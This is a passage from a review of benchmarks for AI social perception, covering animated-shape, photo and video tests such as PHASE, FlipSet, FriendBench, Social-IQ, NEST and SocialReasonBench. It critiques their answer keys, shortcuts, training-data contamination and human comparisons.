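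An early version of the judges' instructions included the score that people typically get on each clip. When Zhang and colleagues removed this information, the models' average intention score dropped from 2.46 to 2.31. The judges also scored some models from the judges' own developers, but leaving out those scores didn't change the median intention scores. Slightly too strict judges could explain part of the gap between models and people, but probably not most of it, since the average model scored two points below non-autistic adults on a five-point scale.

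### New animations and a model that simulates goals

Testers can avoid the problem of old clips by generating new ones. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) made PHASE, a set of 500 animations in the style of Heider and Simmel. Two trapezoids move around a space with walls, circles that they may be able to push, and a colored square in each corner. Each trapezoid has one of 36 goals, such as getting the blue circle to the red square or keeping it away. The animators set the goals, so the answer key doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

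In a test with 200 people and 100 of the animations, participants correctly identified the relation between the two trapezoids (friendly, neutral or adversarial) 89% of the time and their goals 78% of the time. The goal score is more impressive, because guessing would get about a third of relations right but only about 3% of goals. Participants also agreed closely with one another. The average answers of two random halves of the group correlated at .92 for goals and .96 for relations.

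Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) did worse than people. Its probabilities for the possible goals and for the possible relations both correlated with people's answers at below .6. Ying and colleagues report that it had particular trouble when the two trapezoids were trying to move the same circle to different places. A smaller neural network, trained on PHASE itself, got none of the relations right in such scenes. It often mistook a tug-of-war for teamwork, probably because both trapezoids move together with the circle, a shortcut available even without faces or dialogue.

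Ying and colleagues compared these systems with SIMPLE, their own model of how people might do the task. It starts with about 15 guesses, each specifying both trapezoids' goals, their attitude to each other and their strength. For each guess, a planner works out what the trapezoids would do and a physics engine works out what would happen. SIMPLE then compares the simulated paths with the real ones:

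probability of a guess ∝ prior probability × exp(−β × total distance between simulated and real positions)

The constant β sets how heavily to penalize a mismatch. SIMPLE then picks a short stretch of the animation, favoring stretches where the simulation was least accurate, and uses it to propose a better guess. After six rounds, it adds up the probabilities of all guesses that share a given goal. For instance, if a trapezoid pulls at a heavy circle that hardly moves, a guess that the trapezoid wants to move the circle but is weak will reproduce the scene better than a guess that it has the same goal but is strong.

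SIMPLE's answers correlated with people's at .82 for goals and .78 for relations. It was about as accurate as people in most kinds of scene, but when the trapezoids competed for an object, it got 59% of goals right, compared with 76% for people. This suggests that working backwards from behaviour to goals can produce human-like answers. The comparison with Gemini is uneven, though, because SIMPLE gets the exact position of every shape, while Gemini has to find the shapes in a video. SIMPLE also appears to use the same simulator that produced the animations. Gemini's low scores could therefore come from poor vision, poor physics or poor social reasoning.

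A version of SIMPLE without physics did well at recognizing when two trapezoids were ignoring each other, but got only 35% of their goals right in the same scenes. A test of relations alone would not have revealed this weakness.

### What the monkey sees

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, tested how well models identify what something looks like to another viewer, which is harder than identifying whether the viewer can see it. Each photograph in their test, FlipSet, shows a card with a few characters on it, such as "81", and a toy monkey on the far side. The task is to identify what the monkey sees. According to the answer key, the monkey sees the characters upside down, so the correct answer for "81" is "18".

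Across 103 models with publicly available weights or interfaces, average accuracy was 9%, compared with 25% for guessing. The best model got 34% right. The models gave the camera's view ("81") in 76% of answers. Many of the models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the result applies to an earlier generation.

The answer key also has a serious problem. It assumes the monkey sees the characters upside down, which would be true only if the card were lying flat between the monkey and the camera. The card stands upright with its back to the monkey, so the monkey would see a blank back or, if the ink showed through, a mirror image. In one example, the card shows "q" and a model answers that it will look like "p" from the other side, which is the correct mirror image, but the key requires "b". Some models may have chosen the camera's view because none of the four options described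 what the monkey would see.

Wang and colleagues also gave 24 of the models two control tasks with the same pictures. The models were right 90.4% of the time about whether the monkey's view differed from the camera's. They scored 26.1% when asked only to rotate the characters, and 10.3% on the full task. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have both necessary abilities but can't combine them.

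The averages support a simpler explanation. A score of 26.1% is hardly better than guessing, so most of the models couldn't rotate the characters. Such a model has to guess when asked for a rotation, but when asked what the monkey sees, it can answer with the characters as shown. Its score would then drop well below chance without any failure to combine abilities. A few models' scores are better evidence for Wang and colleagues' view. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 50.5% on rotation and 33.9% on the full task. But only the rotation question included an instruction to rotate anything, and the upright card gave the model no reason to do so otherwise.

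Passing FlipSet wouldn't show much either, because every item uses a half turn. Prunty and colleagues showed models an overhead view of a figure in a room and asked how a symbol on the floor looked to the figure, which could face any direction. o3 and o4-mini did best when the figure's view was nearly the same as the model's or nearly opposite, and worse in between. Prunty and colleagues suspect that the models use a rule, such as changing 6 to 9, instead of working out each view.

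### Whether bare scenes remove shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues chose blocks and triangles because faces, dialogue and familiar settings can give away the answer in tests that use films or household videos. If a character is crying, a model can answer that she is sad without understanding what happened to her. They argue that removing those cues makes it easier to tell whether a model infers mental states or matches social patterns.

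Bare scenes remove those shortcuts but introduce others. In these studies, models seem to have relied on the numbers painted on blocks, the look of a scene with two triangles, shapes that move together, and rules for half turns. These shortcuts are easier to find than those in a film because the experimenter can renumber the blocks or reverse the frames without changing anything else. This ease of detection is a better argument for simple scenes than the claim that they have fewer shortcuts.

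The main objection is that people normally use faces and dialogue as evidence too. Someone who asks for a block usually glances at it, and may have mentioned it a minute earlier, so a model that relies on such cues is doing what a sensible listener does. Ying and colleagues accept that shapes on a flat surface leave out gaze, bodies and fine movements. As with Brunswik's size judgments, a low score on a bare scene doesn't show that a model would fail if it had more cues.

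Models may also score lower because the scenes are unfamiliar. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 37 models about people's intentions in real-world scenes and about how a group of cans looked to a doll. Every model beat chance on intentions, but none did on the doll's view. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the models had probably trained on more pictures like the real-world ones. They argue that the models must nevertheless be egocentric, because they scored below chance, whereas models confused by strange pictures would score near it. However, a model that can't make sense of an odd scene may describe the cans as the picture shows them, which would also put its score below chance.

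The Director Task shows that adding information can make a test clearer. In a real conversation, people usually know what the speaker is aware of. Guo and colleagues added one sentence that supplied this knowledge, and most of the errors that had looked like a failure to use another person's view went away. Zhang and colleagues recommend pairing abstract tests with natural ones. Putting the missing cues back into the same scene one at a time would be even more informative. For example, the director could glance at the medium block while asking for the largest.

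## Photographs and short clips of real events

Pictures and video of real events include the glances, postures and surroundings that tabletop scenes leave out. But the tester no longer controls the scene, so has to establish the right answer another way. Some testers use a recorded fact, such as where the ball was in a soccer match or whether two people had met before. Others ask people to rate the scene, for instance on how friendly it looks, and treat the average rating as correct.

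When the correct answer is a recorded fact, a model's score measures how often it is right. People can be wrong too, so a model can score higher than they do. If the answers come from human judgments, such as the annotators' marks in GazeFollow, the score measures only how closely the model agrees with people. For example, if most raters mistake two colleagues for a couple, a model that recognizes them as colleagues loses credit.

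Ratings are still the natural answer key for questions about people's impressions, such as whether a scene looks tense. When the answer key is a recorded fact, the picture may not contain enough information to work it out. People's scores on the same questions give some idea of how much information there is.

### Finding a missing ball

In *SPOT THE BALL*, Balamurugan, Wu and colleagues (2025) took 150 frames from YouTube footage of soccer, volleyball and three-a-side basketball, and used an image generator to paint over the ball. They laid a 60-cell grid over each picture and asked which cell the ball had been in. Players usually watch the ball and move in response to it, so their gaze and posture are evidence of where it is.

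The 150 human participants, 50 for each sport, were right from about 20% of the time in soccer to 34% in basketball. The four models tested were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, all from 2024 or early 2025, and none was right more than 17% of the time in any sport.

The ball covered between 2.1 and 2.4 cells on average, and any of those cells counted as correct, so a random guess would be right about 4% of the time. That baseline is slightly too low, because the ball tends to be near the middle of the picture. In basketball, 56% of the correct cells were in a central block of 15, so picking at random from that block would be right about 9% of the time. The same strategy would be right about 6% of the time in the other two sports. The better models probably used a little information from the pictures.

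Balamurugan and colleagues conclude that the models guessed near players or near the middle, while people used gaze and posture. The evidence that the models guessed near players is fairly good, since about 90% of their guesses were close to a player, compared with 65% to 75% of people's guesses and 52% of the actual balls. This would explain why the models did worst at volleyball, where the ball is often in the air, away from the players.

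The evidence for a bias toward the middle is weak. People favored the central block more than every model did in soccer and basketball, and more than every model except Gemini in volleyball. Always guessing the middle would have beaten the models in soccer, missing the ball by an average of 123 pixels. The models missed by 133 to 148, depending on the model and prompt, and people by 113. The gap between people and models was much larger in volleyball, where people missed by 72 pixels and the models by at least 143.

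### Whether the errors are social

Balamurugan and colleagues also tried telling the models to consider where the players were looking. In a third version, they first asked the models where the players were, where they were looking and how they were positioned, then included the answers with the final question. Neither version helped consistently, and the researchers infer that the models have "fundamental limitations in social understanding".

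These models were small or inexpensive even when the paper came out. Balamurugan and colleagues presented a version in 2026 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and its abstract lists the same four model families and scores. Readers can therefore infer little from the results about the models of late 2026.

The grid is a bigger problem, because a model that can't place visible players on it will have trouble placing an invisible ball, however well it understands the players. The supplement to *SPOT THE BALL* (2026) reprints GPT's answers about one volleyball picture. Asked where the players were, GPT listed five in red, all in row C. Asked how they were positioned, it listed six, three of them in row B. Asking for the cell of a visible ball would measure this difficulty directly. Human participants had to pass two such items, and the researchers excluded 26 of the original 176 for failing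 attention checks, but they report no equivalent check for the models.

Newer models also have trouble with the geometry of sports pictures. In *Stepping VLMs onto the Court*, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, about badminton, tennis and table tennis. The questions covered counting, distances and positions, and didn't require working out what anyone knew or wanted. Even the best model did worse than people, especially on distances. A poster by Balamurugan and colleagues describes Spot the Ball as a test of "spatial reasoning".

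The players' eyes may also be too small to show where they are looking. On average, a volleyball player covers about 6,600 pixels, the area of a square 81 pixels wide. When asked where the players were looking, Gemini replied that it was hard to be certain without seeing their eyes clearly. Head direction may be the best evidence available here, although it is a shortcut in the tabletop gaze test.

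Knowledge of the sport also helps. Balamurugan and colleagues argue that missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the errors, because sports are common in training data. That is reasonable for the basic rules, but one of their examples counts against it. In that picture, the model guessed that the volleyball was at the net, and they point out that play would have stopped if the ball had hit the net. Knowing volleyball would have ruled out that guess without considering where the players were looking. A model may also have read thousands of match reports without learning where the ball tends to be in a broadcast picture.

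High scores would be ambiguous too. *Multi-Modal Soccer Scene Analysis with Masked Pre-Training* (2025) describes a specialized system that infers the ball's path from the players' movements and small images of the area around each player. The system learns to do this from soccer data, and the task doesn't require it to represent what a player sees or intends.

Painting over the ball may have left traces. The researchers checked the pictures by hand for shadows and other remnants, but a slightly odd patch of grass could still reveal where the ball was. Either people or models might notice it, so it could widen or narrow the gap between them. Repainting a few empty patches in every picture would make such traces useless as clues to the ball's position.

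Models may also have seen some of the test footage in training. The researchers searched YouTube with words such as "best", "highlights" and "moments" to find footage for the larger image collection that accompanies the test. If they found the 150 test frames in a similar way, they will have favored popular clips, which are more likely to be in training data with the ball still visible. As with the triangle animations, familiarity can't easily explain low scores, but it would make a stronger model's high score harder to interpret, particularly now that the pictures and answers are public. Highlights also overrepresent dramatic moments, so even the human scores may not apply to ordinary play.

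Four older models were bad at this task, but the results don't show which part caused their errors. To find out, a tester could turn the players' heads away from the ball and keep everything else in the picture the same. If a model's guesses didn't change, it wasn't using the direction of the players' gaze.

### Friends or strangers

In *FriendBench*, Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed people and models 20-second clips of two people talking and asked whether the two already knew each other. Half of the 96 pairs were friends, relatives, partners or coworkers, and the other half had just met.

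All the pairs played the same game, in which they discussed questions such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. This makes it hard to infer the answer from the topic, since the players have no need to ask about each other's jobs or mention last summer's trip. The researchers excluded recordings in which people acted out a relationship, and no one appeared in more than one pair. They also balanced the two groups by recording site and by whether the two people in a pair were the same gender.

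Separate groups of about 90 people read transcripts, listened to the sound, or watched the video with sound. The researchers' count of 26 models covers 14 models in different settings, and only three of the 14 were tested on video. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the best model in each format and for the majority vote of the people who judged each clip. Guessing would score 50%.

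| | All pairs | Pairs who knew each other | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript: people | 51.0 | 59.6 | 42.6 |
| Transcript: GPT-4o mini (2024) | 56.2 | 20.8 | 91.7 |
| Sound: people | 63.5 | 64.6 | 62.5 |
| Sound: Gemini 3.1 Pro (tested July 2026) | 66.7 | 39.6 | 93.8 |
| Video: people | 71.9 | 70.2 | 74.5 |
| Video: Gemini 3.5 Flash (tested July 2026) | 66.7 | 41.7 | 91.7 |

The transcripts helped almost no one, as the researchers had intended. GPT-4o mini's 56.2% is about what the luckiest of nine models would get by guessing. In the other two formats, the best model's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the majority vote, a higher standard than one person's judgment. The average person got 60.9% right on video. But a test with 96 clips can easily miss a real difference of five or ten points.

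The models made very different mistakes from people. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered "strangers" for 72 of the 96 pairs, so it was right about nearly all the strangers and wrong about most of the friends. People mistook friends for strangers about as often as they mistook strangers for friends.

Girard and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate how well someone tells the two groups apart from how much they lean towards one answer. The first quantity is

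d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of acquainted pairs that someone correctly identifies as acquainted, F is the share of strangers whom they mistake for acquaintances, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. On video, d′ was 1.12 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.16 for the majority vote, so the two were about equally good at telling the groups apart. Under the theory's standard assumptions, Gemini would have got about 71% right if it had leaned neither way. For sound alone, the same calculation gives Gemini 3.1 Pro about 73%, compared with 63% for people. These estimates are rough, because Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook only three pairs of strangers for acquaintances, and one or two more would change its d′ noticeably.

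The lean matters because few real settings have equal numbers of friends and strangers, so answers with similar accuracy scores can differ greatly in how useful they would be. At the error rates in the table, if four in five pairs were strangers, Gemini 3.5 Flash would be right 82% of the time and people's majority vote 74%. If four in five pairs knew each other, Gemini would fall to 52% and the majority vote would get 71%.

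Nobody knows why the models lean towards "strangers". Perhaps they have learned that strangers are more common. Girard and colleagues doubt this because the lean differs so much between models, with Voxtral calling every pair acquainted. But Voxtral is a small model that did no better than chance, and all three models in the video test leaned towards "strangers". The models may also treat a discussion of whether two people would rather fly as a sign that they have only just been introduced. The study used only one prompt, so rewording the question would be an easy way to investigate.

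Girard and colleagues also conclude that people benefit from seeing the speakers as well as hearing them, while the strongest models don't. The models' best accuracy was 66.7% with or without video, and Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 66.7% to 57.3% when video was added. However, accuracy is a poor measure here because, as they point out themselves, it also depends on a model's bias towards one answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash apparently used the video well, since its d′ rose from 0.76 to 1.12, but its accuracy rose by only three points because it also switched from leaning towards "acquainted" to leaning towards "strangers".

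The same pairs tended to be difficult for people and models, even when the researchers compared friends only with friends and strangers only with strangers. For a few clips, most people gave the wrong answer in every format. If the researchers had used the majority vote as the answer key, they would have marked models' correct answers on these clips as wrong.

### Agreement with people's ratings

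An earlier test that did use ratings as its answer key had a more favorable result. *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels* (Santavirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 234 short clips, mostly from Hollywood films, and 468 stills from them. Ten people rated each item on each of 138 features, such as whether someone was laughing, dominant or morally righteous. Despite the paper's title, the final scores are for GPT-4.1 (April 2025). For each clip, the model got eight frames and a transcript of the speech.

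*AI vision* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the model's ratings correlated with the average human rating at .79 for both stills and clips. For 95% of features in stills and 85% in clips, the model's ratings were closer to that average than a single person's were. This doesn't mean that the model is a better judge of people, because one person's ratings include quirks that averaging removes, and the researchers had also averaged five runs of the model. The average of five people's ratings agreed with other people's ratings slightly better than the model's did.

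The model did worse on features such as ignoring or harassing someone. Its ratings can also correlate highly with people's and still be consistently higher or lower, and the model tended to give lower ratings than people when a feature was only slightly present. It refused to rate some items, mostly sexual ones, and the researchers left those out. The scenes are acted, and the films may have been in the model's training data.

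Specialized vision systems have done worse in tests on everyday video. *Modeling dynamic social vision highlights gaps between deep learning and humans* compared more than 350 image, video and language models. According to Popular Science's *AI still can't beat humans at reading social cues*, volunteers watched three-second clips of two people and answered questions about them on a scale from 1 to 5. The image and video models predicted the volunteers' ratings of social interaction poorly. Language models did better using only human-written descriptions of the clips.

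The language models had an advantage, though, because they used descriptions written by people. Someone who writes "a man comforts his friend" has already done part of the social reasoning. The comparison shows that a short description can include much of what people notice in a scene, but it doesn't show that language models are better at detecting it.

Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, tested whether video models could learn what they were missing. They asked 245 people to pick the odd one out from sets of three clips, then compared the resulting pattern of similarities with the patterns inside various models. The best language model, working from captions, explained 13.4% of the variation in people's judgments. The best video model explained 12.4%, and a more recent one, V-JEPA 2, explained 8.6%. Because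 the judgments are noisy, Garcia and Isik estimate that even a perfect model could explain only 21.3%.

They then trained V-JEPA 2 on the human judgments, which raised its score on new clips to 17.2%. A closely related system trained to imitate the caption model scored only 12.3%, so the human judgments contained useful information that the captions lacked. The trained systems also did better on animations of abstract figures interacting, although they had trained only on clips of real people. But most participants were students, the average age was 19.5, and there were only 50 new clips. The systems learned which scenes the participants consider alike, and nobody checked whether the participants understood what was happening in them.

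## Questions about films and everyday video

The most direct way to test whether a model understands what is happening in a clip is to ask it. Many recent tests use films, online videos and home recordings, with multiple-choice questions such as why a woman left the room or what her brother will do next.

To build such a test, researchers choose clips, usually ten seconds to a few minutes long, and write a question about each, with a correct answer and several wrong ones. Other people then watch the clips and check the answers, and the researchers drop items on which people disagree. Language models now write many of the questions and answers.

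The wrong answers are the hardest part. Suppose a clip shows a family dinner at which Priya unwraps a scarf, pauses, thanks her aunt and puts the scarf under her chair. The question is why she put it there, and the options are:

- She is disappointed but doesn't want to hurt her aunt's feelings.
- She hates her aunt.
- She is furious.
- She wants to ruin the dinner.

Anyone can pick the first option without watching the clip, because it is much longer than the others and is the only one that isn't hostile. A better wrong answer would be that she loves the scarf but doesn't want to get soup on it. That is as long and sensible as the first option, so a viewer would have to see her face or hear her voice to rule it out.

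Running a test without the video, as a text-only control, shows how much the wording and general knowledge give away.

### How Social-IQ gave away its answers

The best-known early test of this kind, Social-IQ (2019), had about 1,000 videos of social situations and 6,000 questions, with answers by crowd workers. In *Perceptual Score*, Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) found that a model could easily pick the right answers from the text alone. Right and wrong answers tended to differ in how positive or negative they sounded.

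Guo, Li and Haffari (2023), in *DeSIQ*, showed how bad the problem was by training small models on the answer options alone, without the questions or videos. When choosing between one right and one wrong answer, a network of the type Social-IQ's creators had used was correct 59% of the time. T5-small, a small language model, was correct 100% of the time, with four options as well as with two. Even with the question and video, the original type of network scored only 64% on the two-option version.

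Guo and colleagues then replaced each correct answer with the correct answer to some other question. T5-small still picked the replacement 97% of the time from two options and every time from four. It had learned to distinguish sentences written as correct answers from those written as wrong ones, regardless of the question. Sentiment alone seems unlikely to produce a perfect score, so the sentences probably differed in other ways too. A second version of the test, Social-IQ 2.0, had almost entirely new questions, but T5-small still got 63% right when given only the four answer options, against 25% for guessing.

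DeSIQ is a repaired version of Social-IQ. Its wrong options are all correct answers to other questions, so every option is the same kind of sentence. When T5-small was given only the options, its accuracy fell to about 50% with two options, which is chance, and to 34% with four.

Guo and colleagues call the repaired test unbiased, but some of their results count against this. When T5-small read each question and answer together as one text, it got 62% of the four-option questions right without the video. A version with extra training on social norms got 73%, also without the video. Adding the video raised the ordinary T5-small to 73% but hardly helped the version with extra training. In a variant of DeSIQ that took the wrong options from the same video, adding the video lowered both models' scores.

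The repair probably created a new shortcut, because a model can rule out a wrong option that was the correct answer to another question by checking whether it fits this one. For example, "He is nervous about meeting her parents" doesn't explain why Priya put a scarf under her chair.

### Whether newer tests escaped the problem

*SIV-Bench* (Kong, Zu and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,792 clips from TikTok and YouTube, averaging 32 seconds, and 5,455 questions with five options each. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the initial questions and GPT-4o mini wrote the wrong options. The researchers discarded any question that three models all answered correctly, kept the remaining questions on which human annotators agreed, and had the annotators write 2,359 more.

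*Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) introduced NEST, a test that covers nonverbal behavior in early childhood. Its 1,208 clips are each about 12 seconds long and mostly show young children with their caregivers. The annotators watched without sound, so the answers depend on looks, gestures and movements. The questions range from where a scene takes place to why a child reacted in a certain way.

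The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without video. The NEST scores are for the public part of the test. Guessing would score about 27% on that part, because seven of the nine kinds of multiple-choice question have four options and two have three.

| Test and model | Question and options only | With video | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIV-Bench: Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 24.0 | 61.7 | 20 |
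| SIV-Bench: GPT-4o (2024) | 23.0 | 58.0 | 20 |
| SIV-Bench: InternVL3-8B (2025) | 25.0 | 45.8 | 20 |
| NEST: Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | 44.1 | 76.0 | 27 |
| NEST: GPT-5 mini (2025) | 41.6 | 73.4 | 27 |
| NEST: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (2026) | 46.1 | 69.7 | 27 |

Models score close to chance on SIV-Bench without the video, so the test seems free of obvious giveaways. But the models that exposed the giveaways in Social-IQ had trained on thousands of its answers, while the models tested on SIV-Bench had no such practice. SIV-Bench could still contain a subtler pattern, which a model could learn if the questions and answers were in its training data. To check for one, someone could train a small model on half of the answer options and test it on the other half.

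Text-only controls also can't detect shortcuts in the pictures. Kong and colleagues report that models often relied on the setting or on clothes. For example, models assumed that people in a classroom were a teacher and student, and that two friends wearing different sports teams' shirts were teammates.

Huynh and colleagues conclude that NEST measures visual social reasoning rather than language shortcuts, which is mostly right on average but not for every kind of question. On questions about causes, such as why a child started crying, Qwen3.5-27B scored 60.5% without video and 76.7% with it, so most of its advantage over guessing didn't depend on the video. On questions about what someone was doing at a particular moment, it scored 31.6% without video and 67.3% with it.

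Models also did better on questions about causes than on questions about consequences, such as how a child responded when someone spoke to her. Huynh and colleagues suggest that a reaction narrows down its possible causes, while an action leaves many responses open. But the clip shows the response, so models shouldn't need to predict it. People did better on consequences (94%) than on causes (86%), which suggests that the models relied partly on what usually happens instead of what the clip showed.

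### Comparisons with people

People averaged 87.5% on NEST, and the best model averaged 76.0%. The human scores come from five expert raters who knew the tasks and answered 664 questions between them, so untrained people might do worse. The gap was widest on questions about consequences, where the best model got 60%. It was nearly as wide on questions about whether two people were looking at each other, at the same thing, or neither, where people got 93% and the best general model got 62%. Gaze-LLE, the specialized system from the tabletop gaze test, got 65% on these.

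Yet Qwen3.5-27B got 92% right when asked to name the object people were looking at, slightly more than the human raters. This question may be easier because a model can rule out objects that aren't in the scene and choose whatever people are handling.

The same model also beat people at naming the main activity, 83% to 68%. Only 59 of these questions had human scores, so some of the difference could be chance. People wrote the correct answer choices and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may also have helped the model choose correctly.

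Kong and colleagues compared models with people on only 200 SIV-Bench questions, chosen because they were especially hard for models. Three crowd workers averaged 74.4%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.5% and GPT-5.1 scored 39.0% (both models are from late 2025). Choosing questions this way exaggerates the gap, so these figures don't show how far models are behind people on the whole test.

### What narration, dialogue and still frames change

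Two models taking the same test can receive quite different information about the video. *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings from cameras that people wore during everyday activities. The video stops at a chosen moment, and the questions are about the wearer's goal, beliefs and next actions.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answer options from a human narrator's line-by-line account of the wearer's actions. It wrote the correct answers from the whole account, including what happened after the chosen moment, and the wrong ones from only the part before it. This makes the answer key reliable for questions about future actions. It is less reliable for questions about beliefs, because nobody asked the wearers what they believed. The correct answer to those questions is a belief that GPT-4 Turbo generated to explain the wearer's later actions.

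Right and wrong answers can also sound different when they are written from different information. Li and colleagues noticed that the wrong actions contained more adverbs and that the wrong goals often involved doing something for a tutorial or competition. They fixed both problems and discarded questions that either of two language models consistently got right without context.

The best models, from 2024, answered more than 80% of the questions about goals correctly, but only a little over 50% of those about beliefs and actions. People got nearly 90% right on goals, 70% on beliefs and 77% on actions. Guessing would get 33% on goals and 25% on beliefs and actions. The human scores come from only four people, all from inside Meta, the company that made the test, and they answered about 225 of the questions.

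Some models got still frames from the video, while others got the human narration. Like the written descriptions of three-second clips, narration gives the model a partly interpreted version of the video, but it also leaves things out. In one example, it didn't mention that the wearer was reaching for a pair of scissors, and the models that relied on it had trouble predicting the next action. When the context was very short, a few frames generally helped more than a few lines of narration.

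With more context, the models that read narration improved more than those that saw frames. This may be because of how the video was sampled, and not because models are worse at following a long video than a long text. Each vision model got the same number of frames however long the video was, so longer videos had bigger gaps between frames. A model that gets eight frames from 30 seconds of video can easily miss a glance. More frames may not be enough, since one model did no better with 16 than with 8. People's scores also hardly changed when they saw 30 seconds instead of 5.

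The NEST results fit the idea that models miss brief events. When Huynh and colleagues asked models what someone was doing at a given time, the median model answered correctly about 44% of the time for actions shorter than a second and 60% for actions of five seconds or more.

Dialogue can also make a test easier, because characters often say what they want or feel. *MoMentS* (Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) has more than 2,300 questions about the mental states of characters in short films. Seeing the film generally improved models' scores, though they still had trouble using the pictures. Models that heard the dialogue didn't consistently do better than models that read a transcript. A transcript has no tone of voice, so either the models got little from tone or the words were usually enough. In NEST, by contrast, adding transcripts to the video raised scores by only about one percentage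 point on average. A model could therefore do well on films and still misread a toddler who can't talk.

Scores also depend on the instructions a model is given. *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025) describes a prompt that tells a model to consider first what it sees, then the situation, and then the social norms involved. The prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MoMentS by 5.0 percentage points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 6.5.

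### Plots that models may already know

As with the published test pictures, a model may know about a film from its training data. Plot summaries, scripts and reviews often explain what the characters wanted and why, so a model that recognizes a film may not need to infer this from the clip.

The risk is greatest for tests that ask many questions about a few films. *MovieGraph-ToM*, by Gao, Wang and He, presents a test of theory of mind over long stories. According to *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), the test has 65,600 questions about 30 feature-length films, or nearly 2,200 per film. Knowing one film's plot could help a model answer hundreds of questions.

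*SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead used recordings of *Detroit: Become Human*, a popular game about humanlike robots in which the player's decisions determine which branch the story follows. Its 532 questions each have six options and are about clips that typically last 85 seconds.

The game's branches make it possible to check answers about what would have happened if a character had chosen differently, which a film doesn't allow, because players have tried both choices. In one scene, a negotiator on a rooftop can send away a police helicopter or keep it there. After a clip in which he sends it away, the question is what would have happened if he had refused. The correct answer is that the other character would have become more agitated, as happens in the branch where the negotiator refuses. GPT-4o chose an answer about the wind from the helicopter's blades, which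 sounds sensible but isn't what happens in the game.

This is a better answer key than an annotator's guess, but it records what the scriptwriters decided, and real people might react differently. It also covers only part of the test, since 145 of the 532 questions ask about other branches or about what made a branch possible. Anyone can look up 56% of the answers on the screen or in the game's flowchart. The rest, including about two-thirds of the answers about emotions, require some inference from the script.

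The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three kinds of question. Guessing would get about 17%.

| | Intentions | What would have happened | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2 | 88.0 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 83.8 | 62.0 | 70.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 82.4 | 56.0 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 85.1 | 50.0 | 55.8 |

Comparisons between rows are unreliable. The people and Gemini 3 Pro got video with sound, while Claude and GPT-4o got 32 silent still frames. Gemini models also helped write the test, and the people were five of the researchers, one of whom had played the game. Comparing each model's own scores across the kinds of question is safer. Most of the eight models did significantly worse on the last two kinds than on intentions, emotions and likely actions. Gemini 3 Pro's drop wasn't significant, and only 50 questions are about what would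 have happened.

Because walkthroughs of the game are widely available online, Huang and colleagues replaced the names in the questions and background text. For example, "Connor" became "Agent Alpha" and the company CyberLife became "OmniCorp". They also told the models not to use knowledge from other media. But the video kept its original faces, places, on-screen menus and spoken dialogue. One of the sample questions even quotes a menu option, "Emma and you", which includes a character's original name.

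Huang and colleagues report no run with the original names and no text-only score, so it is unclear whether the renaming prevented recall. A model that recognizes the game from the pictures may only have to work out that Agent Alpha is Connor. The new names could also lower scores by making the text harder to follow, even if they don't prevent recall.

Recall might even explain some of the errors about alternative outcomes, because a model that remembers the game imperfectly could recall the wrong branch.

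Running the test with both sets of names would show whether renaming matters. The researchers could also ask models to identify the game from the clips, then ask the original questions without the clips. Filming new branching scenes with little-known actors would avoid the problem until the footage became public, but it would cost far more than using an existing game.

### Working out which cue a model used

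Questions about video can test whether a model can combine many cues over time, which most tabletop scenes can't test. Priya's pause, her tone of voice and where she puts the scarf each mean little, but together they suggest that she is disappointed. Understanding people in everyday life depends heavily on combining cues in this way.

However, a correct answer seldom shows which cue led to it. The model's answer might be based on the pause, or just on the general pattern that people are often polite about presents they don't like.

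Researchers can remove one cue and see whether the score changes. When Huang and colleagues muted the clips, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by about 6%, with the largest drops on questions about causes and emotions. The sound helped, but the result doesn't show whether the words or the tone made the difference. An unchanged score wouldn't have proved that the model didn't use the sound, because other cues might have taken its place.

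Gat and colleagues proposed swapping an input instead of removing it. For video, this means giving a model each question with the video from another item, and calculating

reliance on video = (normal accuracy − accuracy with swapped videos) ÷ normal accuracy

For instance, a model that falls from 60% to 45% relies on the video for a quarter of its score. In older tests with pictures, more accurate models tended to rely on the pictures less. The method shows how much a model relies on the video, but not what in the video it uses.

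NEST gets a little closer by including clips in which one person does something and the other doesn't respond, which can catch models that report a response whenever two people are together. Models detected actual responses 54% to 57% of the time between an adult and a child, but only 39% to 40% of the time between two adults or two children. Huynh and colleagues think that models infer what is going on from who is present. Responses between people of similar ages may also be subtler, but there are no separate human scores to test this.

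NEST also has models describe the interaction in their own words, without answer options to help them. GPT-5 mini mentioned 44% of the details in the annotators' descriptions and Qwen3.5-27B only 22%, although Qwen had done better on the multiple-choice questions. An AI judge counted the details, and human raters who checked some of the descriptions found a similar gap. Descriptions show more about what a model detected, but a model may mention a pause or a glance that had no effect on its multiple-choice answer.

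## Live conversation and joint tasks

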